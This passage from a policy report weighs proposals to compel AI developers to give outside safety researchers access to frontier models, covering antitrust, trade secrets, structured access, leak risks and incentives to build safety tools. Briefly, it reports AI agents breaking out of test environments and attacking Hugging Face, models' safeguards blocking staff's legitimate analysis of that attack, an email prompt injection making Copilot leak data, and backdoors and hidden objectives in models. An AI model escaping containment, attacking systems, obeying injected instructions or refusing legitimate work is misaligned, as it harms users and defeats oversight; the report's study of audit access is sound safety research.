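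Some companies have already moved in this direction. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the original study, and Anthropic began paying people who found certain ways around its safeguards. Companies that signed the European code have also promised not to retaliate against evaluators, which provides much of the same protection.

A safe harbour would place little burden on developers and would help many researchers, but it does not give anyone deeper access. An interpretability researcher would be allowed to test a model aggressively but still could not read its activations. Harrington and Vermeulen therefore ask for safe harbours, a structured access programme and subsidised API use. They also want developers to keep model versions stable and label them clearly. Otherwise, a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different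 model without knowing it.

None of these academics sells a competing model, but they have a professional interest in compelled access because they would be among those who got it.

### No compulsion

Most opponents of compelled access worry about how developers will respond once the law can take away their control over what they build. They do not object to outside safety research itself.

In *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, Zapata Sevilla (2024) considers whether European competition law should make AI companies supply their models to businesses that compete with them in selling applications. He wants a strict standard that would rarely require them to do so. He held a scholarship at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition and declares no conflict of interest.

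His argument draws on Nicolas Petit, a scholar of competition law, who describes large technology companies as each having a near-monopoly in its main business but competing with the others for new markets. Microsoft, for example, put OpenAI's technology into its search engine to compete with Google, and Google added AI to its office software to compete with Microsoft. Zapata Sevilla thinks this rivalry pushes companies to improve their models because the winner can profit in the markets that depend on those models. If regulators open those markets to everyone too readily, companies will have less reason to invest in the next model.

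Critics answer that the largest companies have already made enough from their monopolies to pay for their research. Zapata Sevilla replies that this leaves out failed investments, such as Microsoft's in Windows Phone and Google's in the social network Google Plus. He accepts that forced access can lead to useful innovation by others, but thinks European authorities currently give too little weight to its effect on investment.

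His argument is about commercial competitors. A university group that examines a model for deception does not compete with the model's developer for customers, so it threatens the developer's reward much less. He also sees a case for letting regulators inspect models to protect public order. He prefers voluntary contracts for other outsiders, with standard terms to make agreement easier. He considers compulsory licences for models used as research tools, but notes that they may be unjustified because alternative models exist.

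Villasenor (2025) defends secrecy in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, his testimony to a US House committee. He is a professor of law and engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, and said he spoke only for himself. He calls trade secrets a vital part of American leadership in AI. He argues that broad disclosure rules would force American companies to reveal what sets them apart from competitors, and that foreign governments would have little reason to care about the damage.

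He also warns that information a government gathers becomes a target for hackers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, would have made companies report how they protected certain model weights and where their largest computing clusters were. Villasenor argues that hackers who stole those reports would have known how to go about stealing the weights. He cites the theft of records on 21.5 million people from American government computers, disclosed in 2015, as a reason to expect that hackers would succeed in stealing the reports.

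This is a strong objection to collecting sensitive files in one place. It is weaker against structured access, where the material stays on the developer's servers, although a careless or dishonest evaluator could still leak what they learned. Villasenor also accepts some compulsion. He says companies may have to give secrets to the government if it promises confidentiality and keeps such demands to a strict minimum. In his view, a company should not be able to use secrecy to escape liability for harm, and courts can let outside experts examine source code under orders that protect it.

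Villasenor rejects the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Someone who shares his view will see less benefit in safety research and so have less reason to accept any loss of secrecy. He also argues that a company can own a trade secret in an algorithm that none of its staff understands. Supporters of access could cite that lack of understanding too, arguing that when a developer cannot explain how its model works, secrecy also excludes outsiders who might find the explanation.

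Developers give similar reasons for staying closed, and they have the largest commercial interest in the outcome. OpenAI cited security and intellectual property in its terms for outside assessors. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading laboratories do not release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. That fear has some basis, since a White House adviser has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3, and in September 2026 the National Security Agency warned of distillation on an "industrial" scale.

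Distillation works through the ordinary commercial interface, however, so keeping the weights secret did not prevent it. The risk of distillation is a better reason to monitor how customers use a model than to refuse access to a few vetted researchers. Klyman and colleagues suspect that companies also fear outsiders will expose flaws in their products, which would give companies the most reason to refuse access where research would be most useful.

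### Cooperation by permission or exchange

Some developers say they would share more with each other if antitrust law allowed it. Anthropic told the US government in 2024 that guidance on what the law permits would help companies work together on safety. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk who writes in a personal capacity, has proposed a set of reforms to address this complaint.

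In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists ways developers could work together. They could test each other's models, share reports of accidents and near misses, exchange safety methods, pool computing power for tests, or agree to pause development when a model showed a dangerous ability. Competition pushes each company to move quickly, and working together might let all of them be more careful without any falling behind.

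American antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm, and would probably judge joint testing this way. A joint pause is riskier because competitors would be agreeing to produce less, and a court might treat that like a cartel limiting its output. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building human-level AI and to help it instead. Felstead thinks this could count as an illegal agreement if OpenAI ever did it.

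In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests several remedies, including an amendment to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act already guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages against registered ventures to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. It does not cover agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for temporary pauses in response to a specific danger.

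Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such an exemption for information and assistance that help prevent or reduce risks from frontier models. Under the draft, the government could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act without Congress by restoring their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and adding a section on AI safety. Under the old guidelines, cooperation was presumed lawful if the partners had no more than 20% of a market, or if at least three other independent research efforts could replace theirs. Felstead doubts that the leading AI companies would have met either test. Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular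 plan in advance. Guidance would be quicker than legislation, but it would not stop private parties from suing, and a later administration could reverse it.

It is unclear how much joint safety work antitrust law now prevents. Felstead concedes that most of this work may already be legal and that the main obstacle may be companies' fear of an investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without an exemption. Felstead suggests that antitrust fears may have kept them from including unreleased models, but commercial secrecy would explain the choice equally well, in which case an exemption would change little.

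Relief would also not improve university researchers' access, because it allows developers to share with each other but does not require them to share with anyone. Developers have their own interest in relief, since a safety exemption could give them cover to discuss release dates or prices. Felstead wants the exemptions kept narrow for this reason.

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, proposed attaching a condition to antitrust protection for AI developers. Developers were already asking Congress for this protection so that they could cooperate on security, including against distillation. Under the proposal, any company that used the protection would have to commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. A company that did not want to publish weights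 could decline the protection.

The institute's main concern is China. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The institute argues that businesses avoid American open models partly because they cannot tell when the next one will appear. It also describes Chinese models as less secure. In a 2025 American government test, the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common tricks to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

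That comparison is limited evidence about the safety of publishing American weights, because good safeguards protect businesses that use an open model unmodified but do not stop an attacker who retrains it. The independent evaluation would therefore need to test the model without its safeguards.

Safety researchers would benefit from the exchange as a side effect. They could read activations and alter the model without asking permission, and nobody could cut off their access. To show how much this independence can matter, the institute cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. When Hugging Face staff asked frontier models for help analysing the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff finished the work with a Chinese open-weight model on their own servers.

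The releases would need to be stronger than the analogs that Upadhyay and colleagues propose. Those analogs are meant to be too weak to compete with commercial products, whereas the Manhattan Institute wants models good enough to win customers from Chinese developers. A stronger model would probably be a better stand-in for frontier models, but it would also be more useful to attackers and cost its developer more sales. The institute believes some models would be strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish without threatening developers' intellectual property, though it admits the range of such models may be narrow.

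The exchange also depends on how much developers want the protection. If Felstead is right that most joint safety work is already legal, developers would be giving up valuable weights for reassurance. They might still accept if they wanted to do something with more antitrust risk, such as agree on a pause or jointly refuse to serve customers they suspected of distillation.

### Where the positions part

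The table sets out the main disagreements. Where a position's supporters have not addressed a question directly, the entry gives the answer their argument implies.

| | Broad duty to share | Duty limited to vetted researchers | No compulsion | Permission or exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What research needs** | Small open models, shared code or equal access to services | Deeper access through an interface, and protection from bans and lawsuits | Access that developers agree to give, plus limited confidential disclosure to regulators | Joint work between developers, or scheduled open-weight releases |
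| **Security** | Limit the size of open models and delay release, or approve the recipients | Keep the weights on the developer's servers | Avoid broad disclosure and government databases that hackers could target | Test models independently before publishing weights |
| **Incentives** | Wider research and competition will outweigh any loss of investment | Developers lose little because their rivals receive nothing | Developers will invest less if they cannot control the results | Developers will share if they gain from it or no longer fear a lawsuit |
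| **Fit of patent principles** | Generic-drug law shows that disclosure and profit can coexist | Exemptions for research are a closer model than compulsory licences | Compulsory licences are hard to justify where alternatives exist | As with a patent, the developer discloses something in return for a legal benefit |
| **Reach of antitrust** | Too slow and narrow, so regulators should set access rules in advance | Of little help to researchers, who do not compete with developers | Should force access only in rare cases | Should leave more room for joint safety work |
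| **Compensation** | None for analogs; regulated prices for access to services | Developers subsidise researchers' use | A price that both sides agree | Protection from antitrust law serves as payment |

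## What safety research needs and whether it can be given securely

Supporters of a duty to share assume that outsiders would do more safety research if they had better access to frontier models. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager tested part of this assumption by tallying which models safety researchers had studied, then asking researchers what work they had given up because they lacked access.

### How far lack of access holds research back

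*Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* collected the safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture, had published since 2020, then added relevant papers that cited them. Of the resulting 66 papers, company researchers wrote 37, academics wrote 18, and joint teams wrote most of the rest.

In 26 of the 37 company papers, the researchers studied a model their own organisation had built. This was true of only one academic paper. Ten academic papers used open models, five used an API and two combined several kinds of access. Six papers relied on an API alone, none of them among the 44 on interpretability or alignment (making a model do what its users want). Five of the six were evaluations, which mostly need only prompts and answers.

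The search started from company papers, so it probably overstates how much safety research happens inside companies. A count of published papers also misses projects that nobody started. Interviews can identify some of these, though Bucknall and Trager spoke to only 12 researchers. Seven of them, all mainly academics, said that lack of access often decided whether a project went ahead. One said their laboratory had done other projects in place of "entire projects" it might have pursued. Another, who studied how models change when trained further, needed a practical way to fine-tune one. Fine-tuning the largest open models was too expensive and complicated.

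Eight of the 12 complained that developers gave too little information about their models. In one published case, a researcher explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human ratings of its answers. He later heard from several credible sources that it had not, so his explanations no longer applied. Another team left out a comparison between two families of OpenAI models because it could not tell how their training differed. Developers could fix problems like these by publishing a few facts about each model, without opening the model itself.

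The evidence suggests that in 2023 lack of access was stopping some academic projects, mainly those that needed to look inside a model or retrain it, while much behavioural testing could go ahead. This is a narrower claim than supporters of compelled access usually make. The situation may have changed since then. *Model access for third parties* warns that the gap between what a developer's staff and outside researchers can use may widen over time.

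### What queries can establish

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers cannot audit a model rigorously. Their main point is that a limited number of queries can prove that a model has a fault but not that it has none.

If an auditor sends $n$ random prompts to a model that gives dangerous answers at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls below 5% once $p$ is greater than about $3/n$, so an auditor who sees none can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than that. After 10,000 clean answers, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that answered 100 million similar prompts a day would give about 30,000 dangerous answers. The estimate also covers only prompts like the ones the auditor sent, so it provides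 no assurance about an attacker's unusual phrasing or a secret phrase that triggers hidden behaviour.

An auditor with access to gradients can search for failures more efficiently, because gradients show which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a bad answer. The search often finds apparently nonsensical strings that no human tester would think to try. Outsiders can sometimes find such failures without the developer's help. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

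Access to activations can provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to look for flattery in its answers, but one with access to activations can also train a classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to flatter users in this way. This is not proof, since a better classifier might succeed, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

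*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries should be the minimum for any audit. The same test works on models of any design, is easy to repeat, and measures how the system would behave in practice. It also carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the paper by Casper and colleagues, which explains why an auditor may need more than the minimum. Google made a stronger claim against deeper access when it lobbied the EU over the AI Act in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, though three of them worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access.

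Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors need more than query access matters most when a law relies on an audit to declare a model safe. Queries may be enough to show a regulator whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but no number of them can assure it that the model has no hidden objective. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose what access they had, so that readers can judge how much a clean result means.

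### The least access each kind of work needs

Behavioural testing needs automated queries and a model version that stays the same during the study, and many evaluations need nothing more. In early 2025, outside researchers at Aim Security Labs found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data. One of the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed said there was still plenty of easy work to do with prompts and answers. Others thought the field would eventually have to go beyond watching behaviour to understand how models work.

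Interpretability researchers need to read a model's activations and usually to change them. A researcher who suspects one part of a model causes a behaviour can set that part to zero and see whether the behaviour stops. Bucknall and Trager point out that neither task necessarily requires the researcher to see the activations themselves. A developer's server could train a probe on the activations and return only its results, or switch off part of the model on request. The researchers they interviewed agreed that mature interpretability methods would be very valuable for safety, but disagreed about whether the field could produce them. This makes the benefit of compelling such access harder to predict.

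Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample involved fine-tuning. Such studies need at least an interface that trains the model on the researcher's examples and a clear account of the training method. Some also require a custom training objective or reinforcement learning. Researchers also benefit from the developer's code and settings, which Casper and colleagues say can take weeks or months of testing to get right.

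Some training-data analysis needs only a search tool that shows whether a given text is in the dataset. A researcher could use it to check whether a model had been trained on the answers to a test. It could also help outsiders tell whether a model copied a worrying behaviour from its data or developed it independently, which one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said they cannot do. Looking for unknown problems, such as the illegal images in LAION-5B, requires scanning the whole dataset. Neither kind of analysis is possible with the weights alone, so even a law that forced developers to publish their weights would not help this research.

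Casper and colleagues list which techniques are possible at each level of access. They find that an interface that runs an auditor's code on the developer's servers allows every white-box method except copying the weights. In principle, then, none of these four kinds of research requires a copy of the model. But nobody has yet settled how to build an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for researchers, and Casper and colleagues call this an open area of research.

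### Whether open models are enough

Researchers would have little need for compelled access if open models could stand in for closed ones. Open weights let researchers study a model's internals without permission, repeat each other's experiments and check a developer's claims, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese AI developer.

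Open models have tended to trail the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that put the lag at between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task. At that rate, a problem that first appeared in a closed model in January might not appear in an open one until between June of that year and November of the next. The estimate is old, and the paper describes mixed signals since then: the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the leading closed models, while Meta's Llama 4 disappointed. In 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that the capabilities of open-weight models "increasingly sit at the frontier".

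A smaller lag between open and closed models would help researchers who study how advanced models behave in general. They still could not use an open model to determine whether a particular closed model has a hidden objective, because that depends on how the developer trained the closed model. An open model with equal test scores may have learned from different data and rewards.

Upadhyay and colleagues' proposed analog model is meant to reduce this difference by using the same data and training objectives as the frontier model. Their case depends on whether a safety method that works in a small model also works in a large one. They cite two sets of experiments with steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers $v$ that researchers add to a model's activations $h$ to change its behaviour. The new activations are $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

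Oozeer and colleagues worked with a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open model, that had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. They found a vector that almost eliminated the behaviour, then trained a small neural network to translate the vector for two larger models, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. The trigger had worked almost every time in these models, but with the translated vectors it worked less than 5% of the time. This was within two percentage points of the result from native vectors, made specifically for the larger models. Across the seven behaviours tested, which included flattery, toxicity and refusal, translated vectors usually came within 5% to 10% of the performance of native ones.

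Lee and colleagues used a simpler method of translation. They took 100,000 random tokens and compared the numbers that represent each token in a small model, $a_i$, with those in a larger one, $b_i$. They then found the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W a_i - b_i \rVert^2$$

and used $Wv$ as the steering vector in the larger model. They moved seven vectors from Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion. As they increased the strength, the larger model's behaviour changed in the same way as it did with a vector of its own. In another test, a vector from GPT-2 Large reduced toxic output in the larger GPT-2 XL by 20% to 25%, the same as in the original model. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, each set of experiments used less than $80 of GPU time.

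These results are encouraging, but the largest difference in size was eightfold. An analog with 0.5% to 5% of a frontier model's parameters would be 20 to 200 times smaller. Lee and colleagues found that token representations stayed similar in models with up to 70 billion parameters, but this is weaker evidence than a successful change in behaviour. The researchers also knew which behaviours they wanted to change, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden objective does not know what it is.

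Both translation methods require data from inside the larger model. An outsider with only the analog could find a promising vector, but the developer would have to translate it and test it. Publishing analogs would therefore produce more ideas for safety methods, but outsiders would still need access to the frontier model, or the developer's cooperation, to test them. Oozeer's vector also worked across two model families from different companies. If that is common, researchers could do some of this work with existing open models, which weakens the case for requiring new ones.

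Some behaviours may not appear in small models. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees mentioned abilities that emerge only in larger models, and other researchers have documented more than 100 examples, such as adding three-digit numbers. One interviewee wanted to study how models keep track of variables, such as when a user tells them to call one thing $x$ and another $y$. GPT-4 did this easily, but an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled, so there was little point in studying how the open model worked.

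Upadhyay and colleagues reply that abilities improve smoothly with size and only appear to emerge suddenly. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its accuracy on each step from 70% to 90% raises its success on the whole task from about 3% to 35%. A test that records only complete successes would make this look like a sudden jump. Smooth improvement could help researchers predict when an ability will appear, but they still cannot do much to study a behaviour in a model that almost never exhibits it.

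### Computing power, skill and money

A university that received a frontier model's weights might not be able to run them. If the model had 1 trillion parameters at two bytes each, the weights would occupy 2,000 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. At the price Upadhyay and colleagues use, about $12.29 per GPU hour, the GPUs would cost roughly $307 an hour, or about $52,000 for a week. Fine-tuning would require more.

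Computing power is also unevenly distributed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing power), and 30 of those offer GPUs. A duty to hand over weights would mainly help well-funded institutions and rival developers, which already own the hardware.

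Under structured access, the model would run on the developer's computers, but someone would still have to pay for the computing. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that API charges could become a barrier because reliable results require so many queries. OpenAI offered researchers subsidised access at the time, but Bucknall and Trager doubted that the subsidy lowered the cost enough. A law that granted access but let developers charge commercial rates could leave researchers like this student no better off.

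Skill is harder to provide, because evaluating a frontier model securely requires people who understand both AI and computer security. RUSI recommends joint workshops because specialists in the two fields have worked too separately. Good documentation would help existing researchers use their time better but would not train new ones.

These bottlenecks affect different kinds of research. The transfer experiments show that a team with a few dollars for computing can do useful research on small models, so lack of access to frontier models did not hold it back. Studying a closed model's internals requires permission, however much money a team has. Compelled access would probably add the most research if it came with computing credits and went first to groups that already have the skill to use it.

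### Why developers cannot recall copied weights

A developer that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, close an account, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses these options for any copy of the weights that someone else holds. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards, combine it with other models or connect it to tools, and then pass on the result, so the developer's safety tests may be a poor guide to the version people end up using. Tse and colleagues add that fixes reach a copy only if whoever runs it chooses to install them.

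Licence terms offer limited protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes despite a ban in the licence.

Giving model weights only to approved researchers does not guarantee that the weights stay private. Meta released its first LLaMA model this way in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, soon leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it. RUSI blames human and technical errors along with inadequate protection.

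The risk of a leak increases with the number of holders. If each has a probability $q$ of losing the file in a given year, and the losses are independent, the chance of at least one leak among $n$ holders is $1-(1-q)^n$. With $q$ at 1%, that chance is 1% for one holder and about 40% for 50. The 1% is only an illustration, and universities could well be easier to steal from than a leading AI company. But companies already face this risk from their own staff. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may leak more know-how than auditors would, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

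The danger from stolen weights depends partly on the thief's resources. The cost of running and retraining the largest models limits criminals as well as universities, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. That cost would do little to stop a foreign government that stole the weights.

Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models can also increase risk, because people who lose legal access may turn to smuggled chips or less regulated providers. His evidence includes an American case involving at least $160 million worth of smuggled Nvidia chips. Not forcing a company to release closed weights leaves access to open models unchanged, so his argument is more relevant to the terms of structured access. Researchers will keep working with whatever models they can download if the process is too slow or excludes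 researchers from most countries.

### A request for access, step by step

In May 2026 RUSI published a framework for weighing the risks of outside access to closed models. Google funded the project, which drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies. The framework rates each kind of access against several security risks. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. The ratings are expert judgements, and RUSI describes some of the threats as hypothetical.

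The table gives RUSI's ratings for access corresponding to the four kinds of research described above. A dash means RUSI gave no rating.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals | Seeing its training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft of the model** | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| **Rebuilding it from knowledge of how it works** | Low | Medium | – | High |
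| **Tampering with the model** | – | – | High | Medium |
| **Getting around its safeguards** | High | Medium | High | Low |
| **Use of its abilities to cause harm** | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| **Accidental exposure of secrets** | Low | High | Medium | High |
| **Stolen login details** | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **Access that continues after approval ends** | Medium | – | High | – |

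Suppose a university group wants to test whether a probe for deception works on a closed frontier model. It asks to record activations at one point in the model for 10,000 prompts, half of which lead the model to deceive. It does not need to change the model or see its weights. RUSI's framework would class the request as reading the model's internals, which it rates as high risk for theft and accidental exposure. It gives the same ratings to a request to read every weight, although the group is asking for much less. Unless whoever decides the case accounts for that difference, the group could face stricter conditions than its work justifies.

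The developer then chooses its protections. RUSI's suggestions include a computing environment that blocks file exports, an interface limited to the approved task, logs of each session, and security screening for staff. The researchers would log in with hardware security keys, and their access would expire automatically. Their contract would ban them from using the data to imitate the model and require them to destroy the data afterwards.

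The group could first write and test its code on a mock version of the model. In the arrangement Casper and colleagues describe, auditors have complete access to the mock version and then submit their finished tests to run on the real model. This avoids wasting time on the developer's servers and lets the developer inspect the code before it runs.

The group also has to export its results. If each recording contains 10,000 numbers, the full set of activations comes to 100 million. The finished probe has only 10,000 numbers, one weighting for each position, and the group may need only the probe and its accuracy scores. The developer could therefore release the probe and keep the activations. Casper and colleagues warn that some calculations on activations and weights could let an outsider reconstruct parts of the model, even if the weights never leave the server. A small sample of the weights,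 however, may reveal very little. A blanket ban on exporting weights would therefore be a poor way to decide what is safe to release.

The developer and the group may disagree over what the study needs or what can leave the server. Casper and colleagues want a process for ruling on a developer's objections to a particular request. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that policymakers create an access programme with an independent mediator, who could rule on these objections. Without one, a developer could cite security to block a study it disliked for commercial reasons.

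Some research would be easier in a secure room at the developer's offices, because researchers could follow up an unexpected result immediately, without asking for a new function in the interface. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. But visits cost more, and would suit a few intensive audits better than hundreds of small university projects. Auditors also lack the career incentives that keep employees loyal. Casper and colleagues therefore cite financial auditing as a model, because its confidentiality contracts and legal rules on conflicts of interest help prevent leaks.

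### The risks that secure access leaves

Even a narrow interface can reveal more than its designers intended. RUSI cites research in which outsiders recovered part of a commercial language model through its API. Keeping a training method on a secure server also doesn't stop people who see it from remembering it. Contractors can expose information by mistake, too. One Anthropic contractor left a folder open to the public with instructions on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, though there is no evidence that anyone misused them.

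RUSI considers permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous form of access, but its list of protections has no separate entry for tampering. Under safeguard bypass, it does list fine-tuning in an isolated environment, which would help by keeping the altered model away from customers. The developer would also have to delete the altered model afterwards, because a forgotten copy with weakened safeguards would be an attractive target.

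RUSI makes developers responsible for every technical control. This is practical because they run the servers, but it also lets them see how outsiders test their models. That may not matter for a scientific study of probes, but an audit may need the power to have logging turned off, which the European Commission already has.

The model itself can also cause a breach. RUSI recognises this possibility but concentrates on people who attack a system or make mistakes with it. Screening the researchers would not have stopped the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke out of test environments in 2026. A test environment also has to contain the model, even when someone has misconfigured the environment.

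How hard it is to provide access securely depends on the research. A study of activations can run without giving the model tools or an internet connection. A test of whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack has to let the agent act, and tighter restrictions on its environment make the test less realistic. The activation study would therefore need much lighter controls than the cyberattack test, even though RUSI's framework treats reading a model's internals as a greater theft risk than sending it prompts.

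## How a duty to share changes the incentive to build safety tools

Developers would probably still build most of the tools that monitor and restrain frontier models, even if outsiders had secure access to the models. A developer that had to share such a tool would lose any advantage the tool gave it over rivals, which is the effect that opponents of compulsion concentrate on. A duty to share would also put each tool into wider use, reduce duplicated work, and give each developer the tools its rivals had to share. No AI law has imposed such a duty, so nobody has measured these effects, but some arithmetic and a few economic models show what the overall result depends on.

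### A tool that three developers could use

Suppose one of three competing developers can build a misuse classifier for $10 million. Any developer that uses it avoids $8 million in losses, such as legal claims and lost customers. The maker earns a further $6 million while its rivals lack the classifier, because cautious businesses prefer its service.

| Rule | Maker receives | Cost | Maker's net gain | Developers using the tool |
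|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exclusive use** | 8 + 6 = 14 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| **Free compelled sharing** | 8 | 10 | −2 | None, because nobody builds it |
| **Licence at 2 from each rival** | 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 | 10 | 2 | 3 |

With the licence, each rival pays 2 to avoid losses of 8, and the three companies together gain 14. Exclusive use is much worse for them as a group. If the maker's extra 6 comes entirely from customers who leave its rivals, the maker gains 4, the rivals lose 6 between them, and the three together are 2 worse off than if nobody had built the classifier.

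More generally, let $c$ be the cost of a tool, $u$ the loss each user avoids and $a$ the developer's advantage from exclusive use. A developer that can keep the tool to itself will build it if $u + a > c$. If it must share the tool for free, it will build it only if $u > c$. Free sharing therefore deters developers from building tools that cost between $u$ and $u + a$, or between 8 and 14 in this example.

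When a tool is cheaper, a duty to share can reduce duplicated spending. If the classifier cost 7, each developer would gain from building its own, and the three might spend 21 on similar tools. With a duty to share, they would need to spend only 7 in total. But each might wait for a rival to build it, since a developer that waits gets the full benefit of 8 without paying. Some duplication is also useful, because three separately built classifiers are likely to miss different attacks, whereas an attacker who gets past a shared one can use the same method on all three companies.

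Now suppose each developer can build a different tool, with the original costs and savings. If all three build and share, each spends 10 and avoids losses of 24, for a net gain of 14. This is the best case for a duty that binds everyone. But the duty alone would not lead developers to build, because each would receive its rivals' tools whether or not it built one, and its own tool would still cost it 10 and save it only 8.

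A regulator could fix this by giving the shared tools only to developers that contribute. Each would then gain 14 by joining if the others did, compared with 4 from keeping a single tool to itself. The regulator would have to check the quality of the contributions, or a developer could hand over something worthless to get the others' tools.

### Why developers may not agree on a licence

In the first example, the developers seem able to reach a deal without any law. The maker earns 4 from exclusive use, so it should accept any fee above 3 from each rival, and each rival should be willing to pay up to 8. A fee of 5 would leave them all better off. The compulsory fee of 2 is lower than the maker would accept voluntarily, but high enough to make the classifier worth building.

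Secrecy can prevent this deal. A rival cannot judge what a secret method is worth without seeing it, and once it has seen the method, it may no longer need to pay. Economists call this problem the disclosure paradox, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A confidentiality agreement helps, but a rival working on something similar may refuse to sign one because the seller could later accuse it of theft.

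The paradox is less of a problem for tools that a buyer can test without seeing how they work. A rival could send 10,000 prompts to the classifier through an interface and count how many dangerous ones it catches. A safer way of training models is harder to sell, because the buyer has to learn the method to try it. A compulsory licence would let the seller disclose the method without losing its right to payment, if a court or regulator could set a reasonable fee.

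Developers may also fail to agree because much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose the classifier still prevents 8 in harm at each company, but 6 of that would have fallen on fraud victims who cannot recover their money. Each developer now saves only 2. The maker would gain 8 from exclusive use or at most 6 from licensing. Since the classifier costs 10, nobody would build it, even though it would prevent 24 in harm. Making developers liable for the victims' losses would restore each developer's saving to 8 and make a licence worthwhile again.

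*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related problem in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Only the businesses bear the direct cost of accidents, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot.

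A provider can charge more for a safer model, but it pays the whole cost of training the model and receives only part of the benefit. It may therefore invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit. The businesses that buy access would gain by jointly paying for more investment, but each negotiates separately, so the provider never receives the extra money.

Tsoy's formulas show how large the shortfall could be. If the businesses pay by subscription and also do some safety training themselves, the provider's investment as a fraction of the industry's best level is

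$$\phi^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

where $\phi$ is the provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and $\rho$ measures how well its training carries over to the businesses' tasks. If both are 0.5, the provider makes only a quarter of the best investment. As $\phi$ approaches zero, it stops investing beyond the model's baseline safety. A law that made a provider supply safety improvements without charging for them could have a similar effect.

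Competition generally leads the businesses themselves to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. In Tsoy's model, the provider has no competitors and catastrophic risks are excluded, so the model is better evidence that payment matters than it is about the effects of forcing frontier developers to share with each other.

### Tools that protect only the public

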